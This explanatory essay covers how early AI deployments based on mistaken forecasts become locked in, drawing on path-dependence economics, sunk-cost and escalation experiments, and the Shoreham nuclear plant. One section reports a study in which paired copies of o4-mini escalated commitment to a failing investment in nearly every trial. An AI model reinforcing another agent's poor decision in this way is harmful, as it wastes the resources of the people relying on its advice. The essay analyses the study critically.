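# How small early AI deployment decisions made on mistaken forecasts become locked in

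## What lock-in is and how a small first step leads to it

A system is locked in when leaving it would now be worse than keeping it, even though a different first choice would have been better. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why some keyboards, railway gauges and programming languages stayed in use after the conditions that had made them sensible were gone. The same thing can happen with artificial intelligence. A company or public body often starts with a small deployment, putting an AI system to real use inside the organisation or with the public. It bases this decision on a forecast of what the system will do, cost or replace, and some of these forecasts turn out wrong.

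Suppose a city council starts using an AI system in one district to sort tenants' repair requests. The council expects the system to handle four in five requests without a clerk, but it handles only two in five. By the time the council is sure of this, the system covers the whole city and sends its output straight to the contractors' booking software. Most of the clerks who did the sorting have left, and tenants have got used to the app. Nobody at the council would buy the system again, but it may still be right to keep it.

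The money, time and effort the council has already spent and cannot recover are a sunk cost. The switching cost is what it would have to spend from now on to leave the system and move to an alternative. Linking the system to the booking software was an example of integration, which means connecting a system to other software, data, contracts and routines so that they come to depend on it. The whole case shows path dependence, a process in which early events change which later choices are easy or possible. The economic historian Douglas Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that choices people make under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions end. Path dependence can be harmless, whereas lock-in, as defined here, always includes regret.

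### Three reasons for staying

People keep disappointing systems for different reasons that look similar from outside. One is escalation of commitment, a bias that leads people to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it or have already invested in it. Psychologists have produced this bias in experiments. Because the bias distorts judgement, the remedy has to address how people judge the system. Someone other than the original buyer can make the decision, or the organisation can write down in advance an exit criterion, which is a condition under which it will stop, shrink or replace the deployment. Reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action is called de-escalation.

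A clear-headed person may also stay with an earlier choice because switching would cost more than it is worth. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) gives the example of a firm with old machinery. If running the old machines costs less than buying and running new ones, the firm is right to keep them, even if they are inferior. Because the firm's judgement is already sound, only a lower switching cost would free it, and the time to arrange that is before the trouble starts. An exit plan lowers the cost by preparing an alternative, exporting data, training staff, and setting aside time and money.

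The interests of decision-makers can also sustain lock-in. A manager may know that abandoning a system would benefit the organisation but end her chances of promotion. Suppliers and whole departments can face the same conflict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with a stake in keeping a technology gather around it and obstruct later attempts to control it.

British coal wagons show how much lock-in can cost. Small, antiquated wagons stayed in use on the railways until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports research by the historian Scott, who found that larger modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent a year to society as a whole. The small wagons stayed because collieries and other private owners held them, and the law obliged the railways either to haul them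 at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The railways also stood to save little until most of the old stock had gone. Scott found few customers who benefited from the wagons' convenience for small deliveries, which another historian, Van Vleck, had cited in their defence. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and the wagons were soon gone.

When people resist changing an arrangement because they benefit from it, the remedy is to change who decides or who bears the cost. Default expiry also helps. The arrangement ends on a set date unless someone decides to renew it, so those who want to keep it have to argue for it openly.

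### When leaving still pays

As an illustration, the council's system might have a five-year life, and an alternative might be £0.5m a year better. Leaving might cost £0.2m after three months, £1.0m after two years and £1.8m after three. Switching is worthwhile if the gain still to come exceeds the cost of leaving. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* adds the standard refinement of discounting the gain, which counts a pound next year as worth slightly less than a pound today.

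| Time of the decision | Gain still to come | Cost of leaving | Net result of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three months | £2.4m | £0.2m | +£2.2m |
| After two years | £1.5m | £1.0m | +£0.5m |
| After three years | £1.0m | £1.8m | −£0.8m |

Each gain is £0.5m times the number of years left (four and three quarters, three or two). Leaving is right at the first two dates and wrong at the third. Discounting at 5 percent a year would reduce the £1.5m gain to about £1.4m, but would not change any of these conclusions. If the gain and the cost of leaving both change in a straight line between the second and third anniversaries, leaving stops being worthwhile a little under five months into the third year.

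Now take a manager who, at the two-year mark, has spent £3m. He reasons that leaving would throw away £3m for the sake of a £0.5m gain, and he stays. The mistake is to charge the £3m to only one of the two choices. The council has spent it whether it stays or goes, so it drops out of the comparison and leaving is still £0.5m better. (What the money bought is a different matter. A working connection or a trained clerk makes it cheaper to carry on, and the £0.5m a year already allows for that.)

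A year later the same manager is right to stay, because leaving would now lose £0.8m. An auditor who looked only at the third-year decision would find nothing wrong with it, but bias in year two has turned an error into lock-in in year three. It can therefore be hard to say afterwards which of the reasons for staying applied, since the answer may depend on the month.

### What makes leaving expensive

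In the example, the cost of leaving rises ninefold in under three years. Connected software accounts for part of such a rise, and railways show why that part is hard to reduce. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal carts of a few mines near Newcastle, where he had happened to work, and more than half of the world's railway mileage now uses it. The gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment because, as Puffert explains, track and wheels wear out at different times and each new piece has to fit the pieces still in service. Many engineers today would choose a broader gauge but do not think conversion is worth the money. Converting Spain's gauge, which differs from that of France, was estimated to cost $5 billion. An organisation that renews its software one program at a time is in a similar position, because every new program has to work with the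 existing AI system.

Data formats also raise the cost of switching. If the council has stored three years of repair histories in categories that only one supplier uses, someone must convert them before another system can use them. Security approvals delay the switch, because a replacement must pass the same checks as the first system before it can access tenants' records. Until then, the council may be paying for both systems.

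Skills and habits are less visible, since they belong to people. The clerks who could sort requests by hand have gone, so the council would have to hire and train others, and tenants would have to learn a new way to report a leak. The economist Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, found this kind of cost decisive in the history of the typewriter. By the 1890s manufacturers could fit a different keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

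### Arthur's model and the quarrel over the keyboard

Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford University, showed how chance events early in such a process can decide its outcome. He set out a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each user chooses whichever is worth more to them at the time and keeps it. Half of the users lean towards A and half towards B. Each technology also becomes more valuable with every adopter, because its makers learn from experience and because users benefit from having what others have. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

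A user who leans towards B values A at a + s·n(A) and B at b + s·n(B), where a and b are her starting valuations (b is the higher), n is the number of earlier adopters of each technology, and s is the value each adopter adds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives that she chooses A once A's lead in adopters exceeds (b − a)/s. In Puffert's numerical version, a user's favourite starts at 10 and its rival at 8, and each gains a point for every ten adopters, so a two-point preference is worth 20 adopters. Once A leads by more than 20, even people who prefer B choose A, and from then on the lead can only grow.

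Until the lead reaches a limit, it rises and falls like a gambler's winnings from coin tosses. Arthur proved that it must eventually reach one of the two limits, and that preferences and costs alone can't predict which. A lead of only ten adopters, which may reflect only who arrived first, raises A's chance of taking the whole market from one half to about three quarters.

In that version neither result is a mistake, but in Arthur's other version one can be. All users are alike, and they know what each technology offers now but do not look ahead. A starts at 10 points and gains one for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains three. The first user takes A, and so does the next, because B still has no users and offers only 4. If people had adopted B instead, after 30 adopters it would have offered as much as A does with the same number. After 90, it would have offered 31 points, compared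 with 19 for A.

Arthur was writing about many separate buyers, but the council is a single buyer. He acknowledged in the 1983 paper that none of his models fit the most common real case, in which people adopt a technology because it suits their conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to it. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. The council has the same kind of problem, but it came from a failed forecast instead of changed conditions.

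The QWERTY keyboard, David's example, became the test case for the theory. The layout came out of efforts, completed by about 1873, to stop an early typewriter's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States can't have had many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and designs that did not jam were appearing. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the layout. David argues that the industry had locked in to QWERTY by the mid-1890s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to a rival layout, the Dvorak, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

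Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed that last claim and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent; the ergonomist Donald Norman, whom Puffert consulted, put it nearer 10. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient answers to the problems of their time. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing instruction spread the layout. He concludes that history mattered, that the loss is modest and that retraining everybody would cost more than it returned. If he is right, QWERTY is a fair example of lock-in, but the coal wagons are a better example of expensive lock-in.

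The theoretical side of the dispute bears more directly on mistaken forecasts. In their 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that foresight and coordination usually prevent the bad outcome in Arthur's second version. For example, the owner of B could sell below cost until it had enough users, then recover the money later. They also distinguished two kinds of regret. In the first, a choice was reasonable given everything anyone could have known, and only later information shows a better path. They denied that this is inefficient in any meaningful sense. In the second, people could have recognised and reached something better but did not. They counted only this as a real failure, and doubted that markets often fail in this way. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that their classification was of limited use and could mislead policy. Puffert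 answers that lock-in is interesting largely because foresight is poor, especially for new and unproven products.

Even by the sceptics' strict standard, the council made an avoidable error by delaying, if the figures in the table were available at year two. Its first purchase may have been honest bad luck, but at year two it would have known of a better course that it could afford. The lock-in at year three also meets the standard, because Liebowitz and Margolis count improvements that were feasible in the past but no longer are.

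A recent paper carries Arthur's equation over to AI. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who can either check an AI system's work or simply accept it. The value of accepting it is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of people who delegate in this way, P the quality of the results, C the effort involved and r the benefit of doing as others do. In Arthur's model a technology improves as it spreads. Hila lets quality fall once n passes a threshold, because unchecked errors multiply and people lose the ability to judge the output. Delegating can remain attractive even so. By the equation, each further user adds to its appeal as long as r is larger than the resulting loss of quality divided by C. A careful worker falls behind colleagues who check nothing, and in the end she joins them. Hila thinks other outcomes possible, for instance where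 institutions require checks or a stubborn minority goes on making them. The argument is theoretical and rests on no measurements, so it establishes that such a decline could happen and leaves open whether it is happening.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In Hila's model the damage appears only after many people have adopted the system. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is clear, he argued, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution that cars would cause.

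This difficulty does not appear in the council's table, which treats the £0.5m a year as known from the start. After three months the council has results from only one district and one season, so it cannot yet tell a poor system from a slow start, but this is also when leaving would cost least. Being able to decide later, when more is known, has a value, called option value. The council keeps that value only while it can still afford to act on what it learns, and each new connection to the booking software reduces it.

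The dilemma does not always hold. North America had six railway gauges in wide use by the 1870s but moved to a common standard soon after long-distance traffic grew. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts path dependence and lock-in among the forces that will shape the spread of AI, but expects that this spread may also branch or reverse. Collingridge himself did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. He proposed making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, choosing systems whose performance suffers little from a mistake, and deliberately managing entrenchment, the process by which other things come to depend on the first choice.

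## The investment experiments: who keeps paying for a failing choice

The council's manager counted £3m of already spent money as a cost of only one of his two choices. Psychologists have been trying to produce this mistake in the laboratory for half a century. Most of their work builds on one experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1974), which Barry Staw circulated as a University of Illinois working paper and published in a journal in 1976. Later researchers have repeated the experiment, reworded it, paid people to take similar decisions seriously and, in 2025, given it to a language model.

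### Staw's business case

Staw gave about 240 undergraduates a case about A & S, a fictitious maker of home and industrial appliances whose profits had been shrinking for ten years. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reprints the figures from his original materials. Over the decade, the Industrial Products division had gone from earning $15.31m a year to losing $0.80m, and the Consumer Products division from earning $14.42m to losing $0.63m. Sales had risen in both, so the two divisions had similar records. The case was set in 1967, when the board had found an extra $10m for research and development, all of which had to go to one division. Half of the students played the company's financial vice-president and chose the division themselves. They wrote a short justification and put their names on the pages.

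The scenario then moved forward to 1972. Some of these students learned that their division had returned to profit and earned $1.28m in the latest year, while the other had lost $4.16m. The rest saw the same figures with the divisions swapped. Each student then had $20m to split between the two divisions in any proportion, and Staw told them to base the split on future earnings.

The remaining students read that another executive had made the first choice, learned whether it had gone well or badly, and then divided the $20m. Staw varied both the news (success or failure) and who was responsible for the first $10m, so the design had four groups.

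Students who had picked a failing division gave it 64.8 percent of the new money on average, or about $13m, compared with 46.0 percent, or about $9.2m, from those who had picked a successful one. Bad news made less difference to students who had inherited the choice. Staw's argument depends on this difference between students who made the first choice and those who inherited it, because everyone in the failure groups read the same figures about the same company, so it should not have mattered who had spent the first $10m.

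### Why people might keep paying

Staw's explanation was self-justification. People who have made a choice want it to turn out right, and more money might still make that happen. The responsibility contrast supports this explanation, but preference could also account for it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, pointed out that people who choose a division usually prefer it, whereas a group that inherits the choice includes people who would have chosen differently. In two experiments, people who had inherited a choice they agreed with reinvested about as much as people who had made it, and responsibility had no effect beyond this preference. If so, handing the council's decision to a new manager will help only if the new manager does not already favour the system.

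Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) studied a simpler effect, the sunk cost effect, in which people carry on because they have already paid. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) describes one of Arkes and Blumer's tests, in which people imagined having paid for two ski trips that turned out to fall on the same weekend. The cheaper trip was more attractive, but people leaned towards the other because they had paid more for it.

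Their radar test resembles a deployment more closely. A company has spent $9m of a $10m budget on a device to hide aircraft from radar, and the project is 90 percent complete when a rival releases a better product. People were more willing to spend the remaining $1m to finish the project than a comparison group was to spend $1m to start it.

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, supplies a possible mechanism. Each further loss hurts less than the one before it, so a person who is already well down has little to fear from losing more. Suppose, as an illustration, that pain grows with the square root of the loss. A project has lost $9m, and another $1m would either recover everything or vanish too. Stopping hurts by √9 = 3, and a second failure would hurt by √10 ≈ 3.16. If p is the chance of success, continuing feels better whenever

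(1 − p) × 3.16 < 3

which is true for any p above about 5 percent. On plain averages the bet is worth taking only above 10 percent, since it stakes $1m to get back $10m. A newcomer with no losses behind her, whose pleasure in gains grows by the same rule, would want a chance of at least 25 percent.

Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tested part of this idea in an economics experiment. They separately varied whether news about an investment was good or bad and whether it came with a gain or a loss. Subjects reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. Losses and responsibility therefore both seem to matter, which neither prospect theory nor self-justification alone would predict.

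In the radar test, the people who had spent $9m were also nearly finished, so a wish to finish could explain their answers just as well as the money could. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, separated the two. In their first experiment, 582 business students considered a similar project with different combinations of money spent and work done. Willingness to spend the next $1m rose from 60 percent when the project was a tenth complete to 72 percent when it was nine-tenths complete. The amount already spent made no reliable difference.

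They then returned to the radar case with 226 students. The table gives the average likelihood, in percent, that a student would authorise the next $1m.

| Money already spent | Project 10 percent complete | Project 90 percent complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | 40 | 59 |
| $9m | 39 | 58 |

How close the project was to completion again had a large effect, and sunk cost had almost none. Conlon and Garland also varied whether the student had made the original investment, and found that this had no effect.

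It can be sensible to finish a project that is nearly done, because only the remaining cost matters. If costs continue at the same rate, a project that is 10 percent complete after $1m needs another $9m, and one that is 10 percent complete after $9m needs another $81m. The students were about equally willing to fund either, so they seem to have responded to the percentage rather than working out the remaining cost. If so, an optimistic progress report would be an effective way to keep a failing project funded.

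### When continuing counts as doing something

People often feel that they should act after bad news. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) explains this with an older study of two football coaches who both lose a match, one after changing his team and the other after leaving it alone. Most readers (78 percent) thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. When readers learned that both teams had also lost their previous match, only 31 percent still thought so, because people expect a coach to act after a defeat.

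Feldman and Wong reasoned that the same urge could push a manager either way, depending on which option seemed like taking action. They rewrote the radar case, with $5m of the $10m budget spent after three years. In one version, the project would end unless the manager acted to authorise more money. In the other, the company had already set aside the whole budget, and the project would continue unless the manager acted to stop it. Participants rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100.

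Participants were more willing to proceed when continuing was the action. Among 82 students in Hong Kong, willingness averaged 57 when continuing was the action and 40 when it was not. The difference was in the same direction in three further experiments, with American participants recruited online in the second and third, although in the second it was too small to rule out chance. Across all four experiments, the effect was d = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53), meaning the averages differed by a little over a third of a standard deviation.

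Feldman and Wong suggest that the classic experiments may have found so much escalation partly because they presented further spending as an action. Their third experiment only weakly supports this. It included Arkes and Blumer's case with its original neutral wording, and the average of 42 was closer to the version that presented stopping as the action (39) than to the one that presented continuing as the action (50).

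This finding complicates the case for default expiry, because renewing an arrangement then requires action, and participants were more willing to continue when continuing was presented as the action. However, every participant in these experiments had to face the decision. In a real office, an arrangement that continues by itself may never come up for discussion, and default expiry at least forces someone to consider it. The experiments suggest that a renewal meeting should offer an alternative that also feels like taking action. Sleesman, in *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, similarly advises managers to choose between continuing and pursuing something else, rather than between continuing and quitting.

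### How well the effect holds up

The best support for escalation comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled more than 160 studies to compare the causes and theories of escalation that had accumulated over 35 years of research. They found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. *The psychology of project termination* draws on the same review and names sunk cost, self-justification and project completion as the causes studied in most detail.

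Roth and colleagues pooled 98 estimates of the sunk cost effect from studies between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a ski trip, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. They found clear evidence of the effect, and its size depended on the kind of decision. It was stronger among young people and students, who have supplied much of the data, so the average may overstate the effect among older managers. Familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably protect people from it.

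Researchers who pooled 20 sunk cost experiments found a large effect, which was larger when the project involved information technology. One possible reason is that nobody can see how much of a piece of software is finished. Developers are familiar with projects that stay "90 percent complete" for months. If Conlon and Garland are right that people keep investing because a project is near completion, such projects are especially dangerous, because they always seem to need only one more payment. The council's system could easily become one of them, since there would always be another contractor to connect or another category of repair to add.

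However, in many of the pooled experiments, the amount of money spent rose with the amount of work completed, and pooling the results does not separate their effects. A large pooled effect shows that people in such scenarios tend to carry on, but it is weaker evidence that they do so because of the money.

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have been less successful. Armstrong and colleagues changed the subject of the case from research to advertising or product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. On average, the students reinvested 54.1 percent of the money after failure and 55.2 percent after success. In five of the seven comparisons, they reinvested less after failure, the opposite of escalation. Some groups were small, and one test had only about a two-thirds chance of detecting even a large effect, but it is hard to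 attribute almost no average difference across seven comparisons to bad luck. Armstrong and colleagues also cite an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, in which 96 people under Staw's strongest condition reinvested an average of 46 percent, far below the 64.8 percent in Staw's experiment.

Armstrong and colleagues had no group that inherited the first choice, so they could not test the effect of responsibility. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers tested it with a Polish translation of the original case (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021). Their sample was also 365 people, one and a half times the size of Staw's. Participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. Only 40 split the money evenly, so indifference to the task is an unlikely explanation.

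The Polish study left out the step in which Staw's responsible students wrote down reasons for their choice. Białek and colleagues considered that writing step a confound, because writing something down also improves memory for it. But if people escalate to justify themselves, having them write a justification is one of the likelier ways to make them escalate. The study is therefore strong evidence against a broad responsibility effect but weaker evidence against the effect Staw reported.

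Later attempts at replication have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings on responsibility. The researchers preregistered that replication, recording their plans before they collected the data.

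Most of these participants were deciding about imaginary money. Effects tend to be weaker, and sometimes reversed, when people have something at stake. In a computer game that Roth and colleagues describe, players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), whom Białek and colleagues cite, found the usual sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the opposite effect when the same people made actual decisions in an experimental task. People who overcorrect in this way would abandon some projects they ought to finish.

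The experiments also leave unclear what happens when people make the same decision repeatedly, as they do with a deployment. Some researchers found that people escalated at first and then stopped as the bad news continued, but Staw and Fox (1977) found that people invested more in the third round than in the second. The next section covers evidence from real organisations, which make such decisions year after year.

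### When persistence is reasonable

Even when people do escalate, they may not be making a mistake. The management scholar Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that the experiments showed only that people decide differently after failure than after success, not that their decisions were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues agree, and the A & S case supports them, since it gives no estimate of what a dollar of research would earn in either division. Research can take more than five years to pay off, and a division in trouble might benefit more from it than one that is recovering. Participants in the marketing versions gave sensible reasons for their choices, such as spreading the money under uncertainty and avoiding abrupt changes until they knew more. In one experiment, 61 percent said they would have liked more information. For the council at three months, too, continuing for a while may be the best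 way to learn more.

Staw's design provides a partial answer to Bowen. Whatever the correct split of the $20m is, it doesn't depend on who made the first choice. If people who made that choice give a failing division more than newcomers do, something other than the figures is influencing at least one of the groups. This answer works only when the responsibility effect appears, and often it doesn't. When it does, the preferences that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured may explain it, and a person who prefers one division after studying both is not necessarily biased.

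Sunk costs can also be informative. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that past spending shows what someone once thought a project was worth, perhaps after more thought or with better evidence than the present decision-maker has. The argument is strongest for an inherited project whose original reasons are no longer on file. It hardly applies to the council, which knows why it bought the system and that the forecast behind the purchase has failed.

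Persistence can also benefit the manager personally. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants and found that people trust decision-makers who escalate their commitment. Sleesman describes outside analysts praising chief executives as bold and decisive for persisting with failing strategies. A manager who persists for this reason would not change course if someone explained sunk costs to her, but she might if her superiors stopped treating an early exit as a sign of weakness.

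### A language model takes the test

Organisations now let language models make some decisions of this kind or advise the people who make them. Because these models learn from human writing, they might have acquired the human tendency to escalate. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested for this tendency in o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, using 6,500 trials across four studies.

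The first study repeated Staw's design with 500 trials in each of the four groups. The table shows the share of the $20m that went to the division chosen at the start, both in these trials and among the human participants.

| Who decided | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Staw's experiment, own choice | 65% | 46% |
| Students in the seven marketing tests, own choice | 54% | 55% |
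| o4-mini, own choice | 23% | 72% |
| o4-mini, inherited choice | 26% | 71% |

Acting alone, the model favoured successful divisions much more strongly than people did. It gave a failing division it had chosen $4.65m on average and never more than $8m. It gave slightly more ($5.18m) to a failing division it had inherited, so responsibility had a small effect in the opposite direction to the one Staw found.

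The model may have recognised the test, however. Barkett and colleagues kept the original story and even its dates, 1967 and 1972, and researchers have described the case in print for decades. A model trained on that literature could have learned which answer experts approve of. Testing whether it reasons the same way about an unfamiliar budget would require a new case with the same structure.

In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had already made the first investment. When that investment had failed and he proposed putting more into the same division, the model never agreed in 500 trials. Barkett and colleagues present this as further evidence of rational judgement, but the other results suggest that o4-mini was a poor adviser, even if it did not escalate. After a success, it supported moving money to the other, failing division in 85.8 percent of trials. After a failure,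 when moving the money made much better sense, it supported the move in only 12.6 percent.

The results changed again when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. All 500 trials began with a failed investment for which the agents were responsible. Escalation occurred in 46.2 percent of trials where one agent decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2 percent (249 of 251) where the two decided together as equals. The scenario was still Staw's, so if the model had recognised it when acting alone, that recognition did not prevent escalation here. Two equal agents may have reinforced each other's first idea when an agent acting alone would have dropped it.

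The size of this effect is hard to judge, because Barkett and colleagues do not define how much money counts as escalation. They also report that 48.7 percent of the money went to Consumer Products overall, which does not fit their figures of 46.2 and 99.2 percent for the two conditions, since those would average about 73 percent. The gap between the conditions is so wide that some of it might well remain under a different threshold, but 99.2 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often AI teams escalate. The result still gives organisations that plan to use several agents together a reason to test them that way, since o4-mini showed no sign of this behaviour on its own.

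In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years, but that division was now declining while a competing one gained. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, his job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college tuition. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget. It gave that division at least 60 percent of the budget in 97.45 percent of the trials.

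This study had no control condition in which the model saw the same two divisions without the personal story. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, so they cannot say how much the story contributed or which part of it mattered. The stock options are a particular problem because they gave the executive a financial reason to support the division. A model playing him faithfully might support it without any bias about past spending.

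The 2,000 trials also contain less information than 2,000 people would have provided. The lower quartile and median allocations were both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and maximum were both 83.60 percent, so at least half of the answers were one of these two figures. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that later models may behave differently. A useful replication would include several models, an unfamiliar company and a version in which the executive has nothing personal at stake.

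## Escalation in the field: the Shoreham nuclear plant, draft picks and bank loans

Participants in the investment experiments divided imaginary money, whereas managers in real organisations risk their careers and other people's money, and many face the same decision every year for a decade. Some researchers have looked for escalation among these managers by following a single disastrous project from beginning to end, and others by searching the records of many similar decisions for signs that past spending influenced them. The best-known single case is Shoreham, a nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York, that cost more than $5bn and never entered commercial service.

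### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), the local electricity supplier, announced the plant in 1966. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) puts the estimated cost at that time at $75m. *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (1987), a ruling by the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, on how much of the cost customers should bear, gives $124m for the plans that LILCO's board approved in 1965. The plant ended up costing more than 40 times either estimate, while American consumer prices rose less than fourfold. In 1980, NRRI's *Construction Cost Overruns*, a report on utility building costs, still said only that the final cost would be "at least five times" the first estimate.

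The demand forecast behind such plants was also wrong. In the 1960s, American utilities were used to sales growing by about 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles sales in a decade. After the oil shock of 1973, national growth fell to less than half that rate. By then LILCO had already enlarged its plant by half.

The company had several chances to stop or change course. The table is based on the court's account up to 1977 and on Ross and Staw for the end.

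| Year | Warning or setback | What LILCO did |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Its vice-president of engineering advised deferring the plant because the regulatory and economic outlook was poor | Authorised an 820-megawatt reactor in place of the planned 540 |
| 1971 | A federal court subjected nuclear licensing to environmental law | Halted engineering at 55 percent complete, having aimed to reach 80 percent without a break |
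| 1973 | The construction permit came through, but the engineering drawings were behind | Started building in June |
| 1976 | Work on site was close to gridlock | Set up a joint management group with its contractor, then a task force |
| 1977 | Consultants reported that neither LILCO nor the contractor was providing leadership | Took over supervision, with staff who had no relevant nuclear experience |
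| 1989 | Local and state opposition continued | Agreed with New York State to abandon the plant |

Few of these decisions resemble the simple spending choice in Staw's experiment. LILCO often reacted to bad news, but did so badly. It ordered the 1971 halt two weeks after the federal ruling without studying what a halt would cost. When planning resumed, the contractor assigned new, less experienced engineers, and LILCO had lost its priority with suppliers. The company had also enlarged the reactor without enlarging the containment area around it, so workers got in one another's way. The 1976 task force took charge of part of the reactor building and greatly improved the piping work, but it disbanded in December and the contractor did not adopt its methods. Within a month, progress was worse than before the task force began.

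New York's Public Service Commission concluded in 1985 that LILCO had spent $1.395bn imprudently and barred it from charging customers for that amount. Three of the seven commissioners wanted to exclude at least $1.875bn. Even the lower figure is about a quarter of the plant's total cost, and poor management would have wasted that money whether or not anyone was biased towards continuing.

A large overrun is also not evidence of escalation in itself. *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment* (Camerer and Weber, 1998) gives the example of a film with a budget of $150m and expected revenue of $200m. Partway through, the studio has spent $200m and needs another $85m. If an unfinished film is worth nothing, the studio should finish it, because spending another $85m will bring in $200m. It will still lose $85m overall, because the original cost forecast was too low.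 To show that LILCO escalated in 1976, for example, one would need that year's best estimates of the remaining cost and the finished plant's value.

Ross and Staw focused on why the company kept going, and found support for a temporal model in which the main causes of persistence change as a project ages. At first the project itself matters most, because it promises a large return and early setbacks look temporary. When results become doubtful, psychological causes such as self-justification and social causes such as the fear of losing face grow stronger. By the time the losses are plain, the organisation has tied staff, suppliers and finances to the project, and those ties can keep it going even after its champions have stopped believing in it.

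The court's account fits the beginning and end of this sequence better than the middle. By the 1980s LILCO's finances depended on how much of the plant it could charge to customers, and a plant that never ran would have been hard to charge for. The company therefore had a financial reason to finish it, even without any bias. Social ties were present from the start. LILCO hired its main contractor, Stone and Webster, on the advice of its own executive vice-president, whose son-in-law represented the contractor and got the credit for winning the work. LILCO agreed to pay the contractor's costs plus a fee, without the prior board approval that company policy required. Self-justification is harder to find. The directors who overruled their vice-president of engineering in 1968 may have been defending an earlier choice, or may simply have disagreed with him.

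LILCO left Shoreham through a negotiated settlement, not because it changed its mind. McCaffrey's *The Politics of Nuclear Power* follows the last years through a dispute over emergency planning, the creation of the Long Island Power Authority, a choice between public takeover and a settlement, and federal opposition to that settlement. A settlement can divide a loss among several parties, which a company deciding alone cannot do. This one came only after LILCO had built the plant, so on cost alone the case for stopping was weaker than in the early 1970s, just as the city council's case for leaving its repair system had weakened by the third year.

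### Draft picks

Professional basketball offers hundreds of comparable decisions and a public record of how each one turned out. Every year the teams of the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in a draft. A team that uses an early pick gives up the chance to take somebody else and pays the new player more than it would pay a later pick. Once the season starts, coaches can watch everyone play, so what the team gave up for a player should no longer affect how long he is on court.

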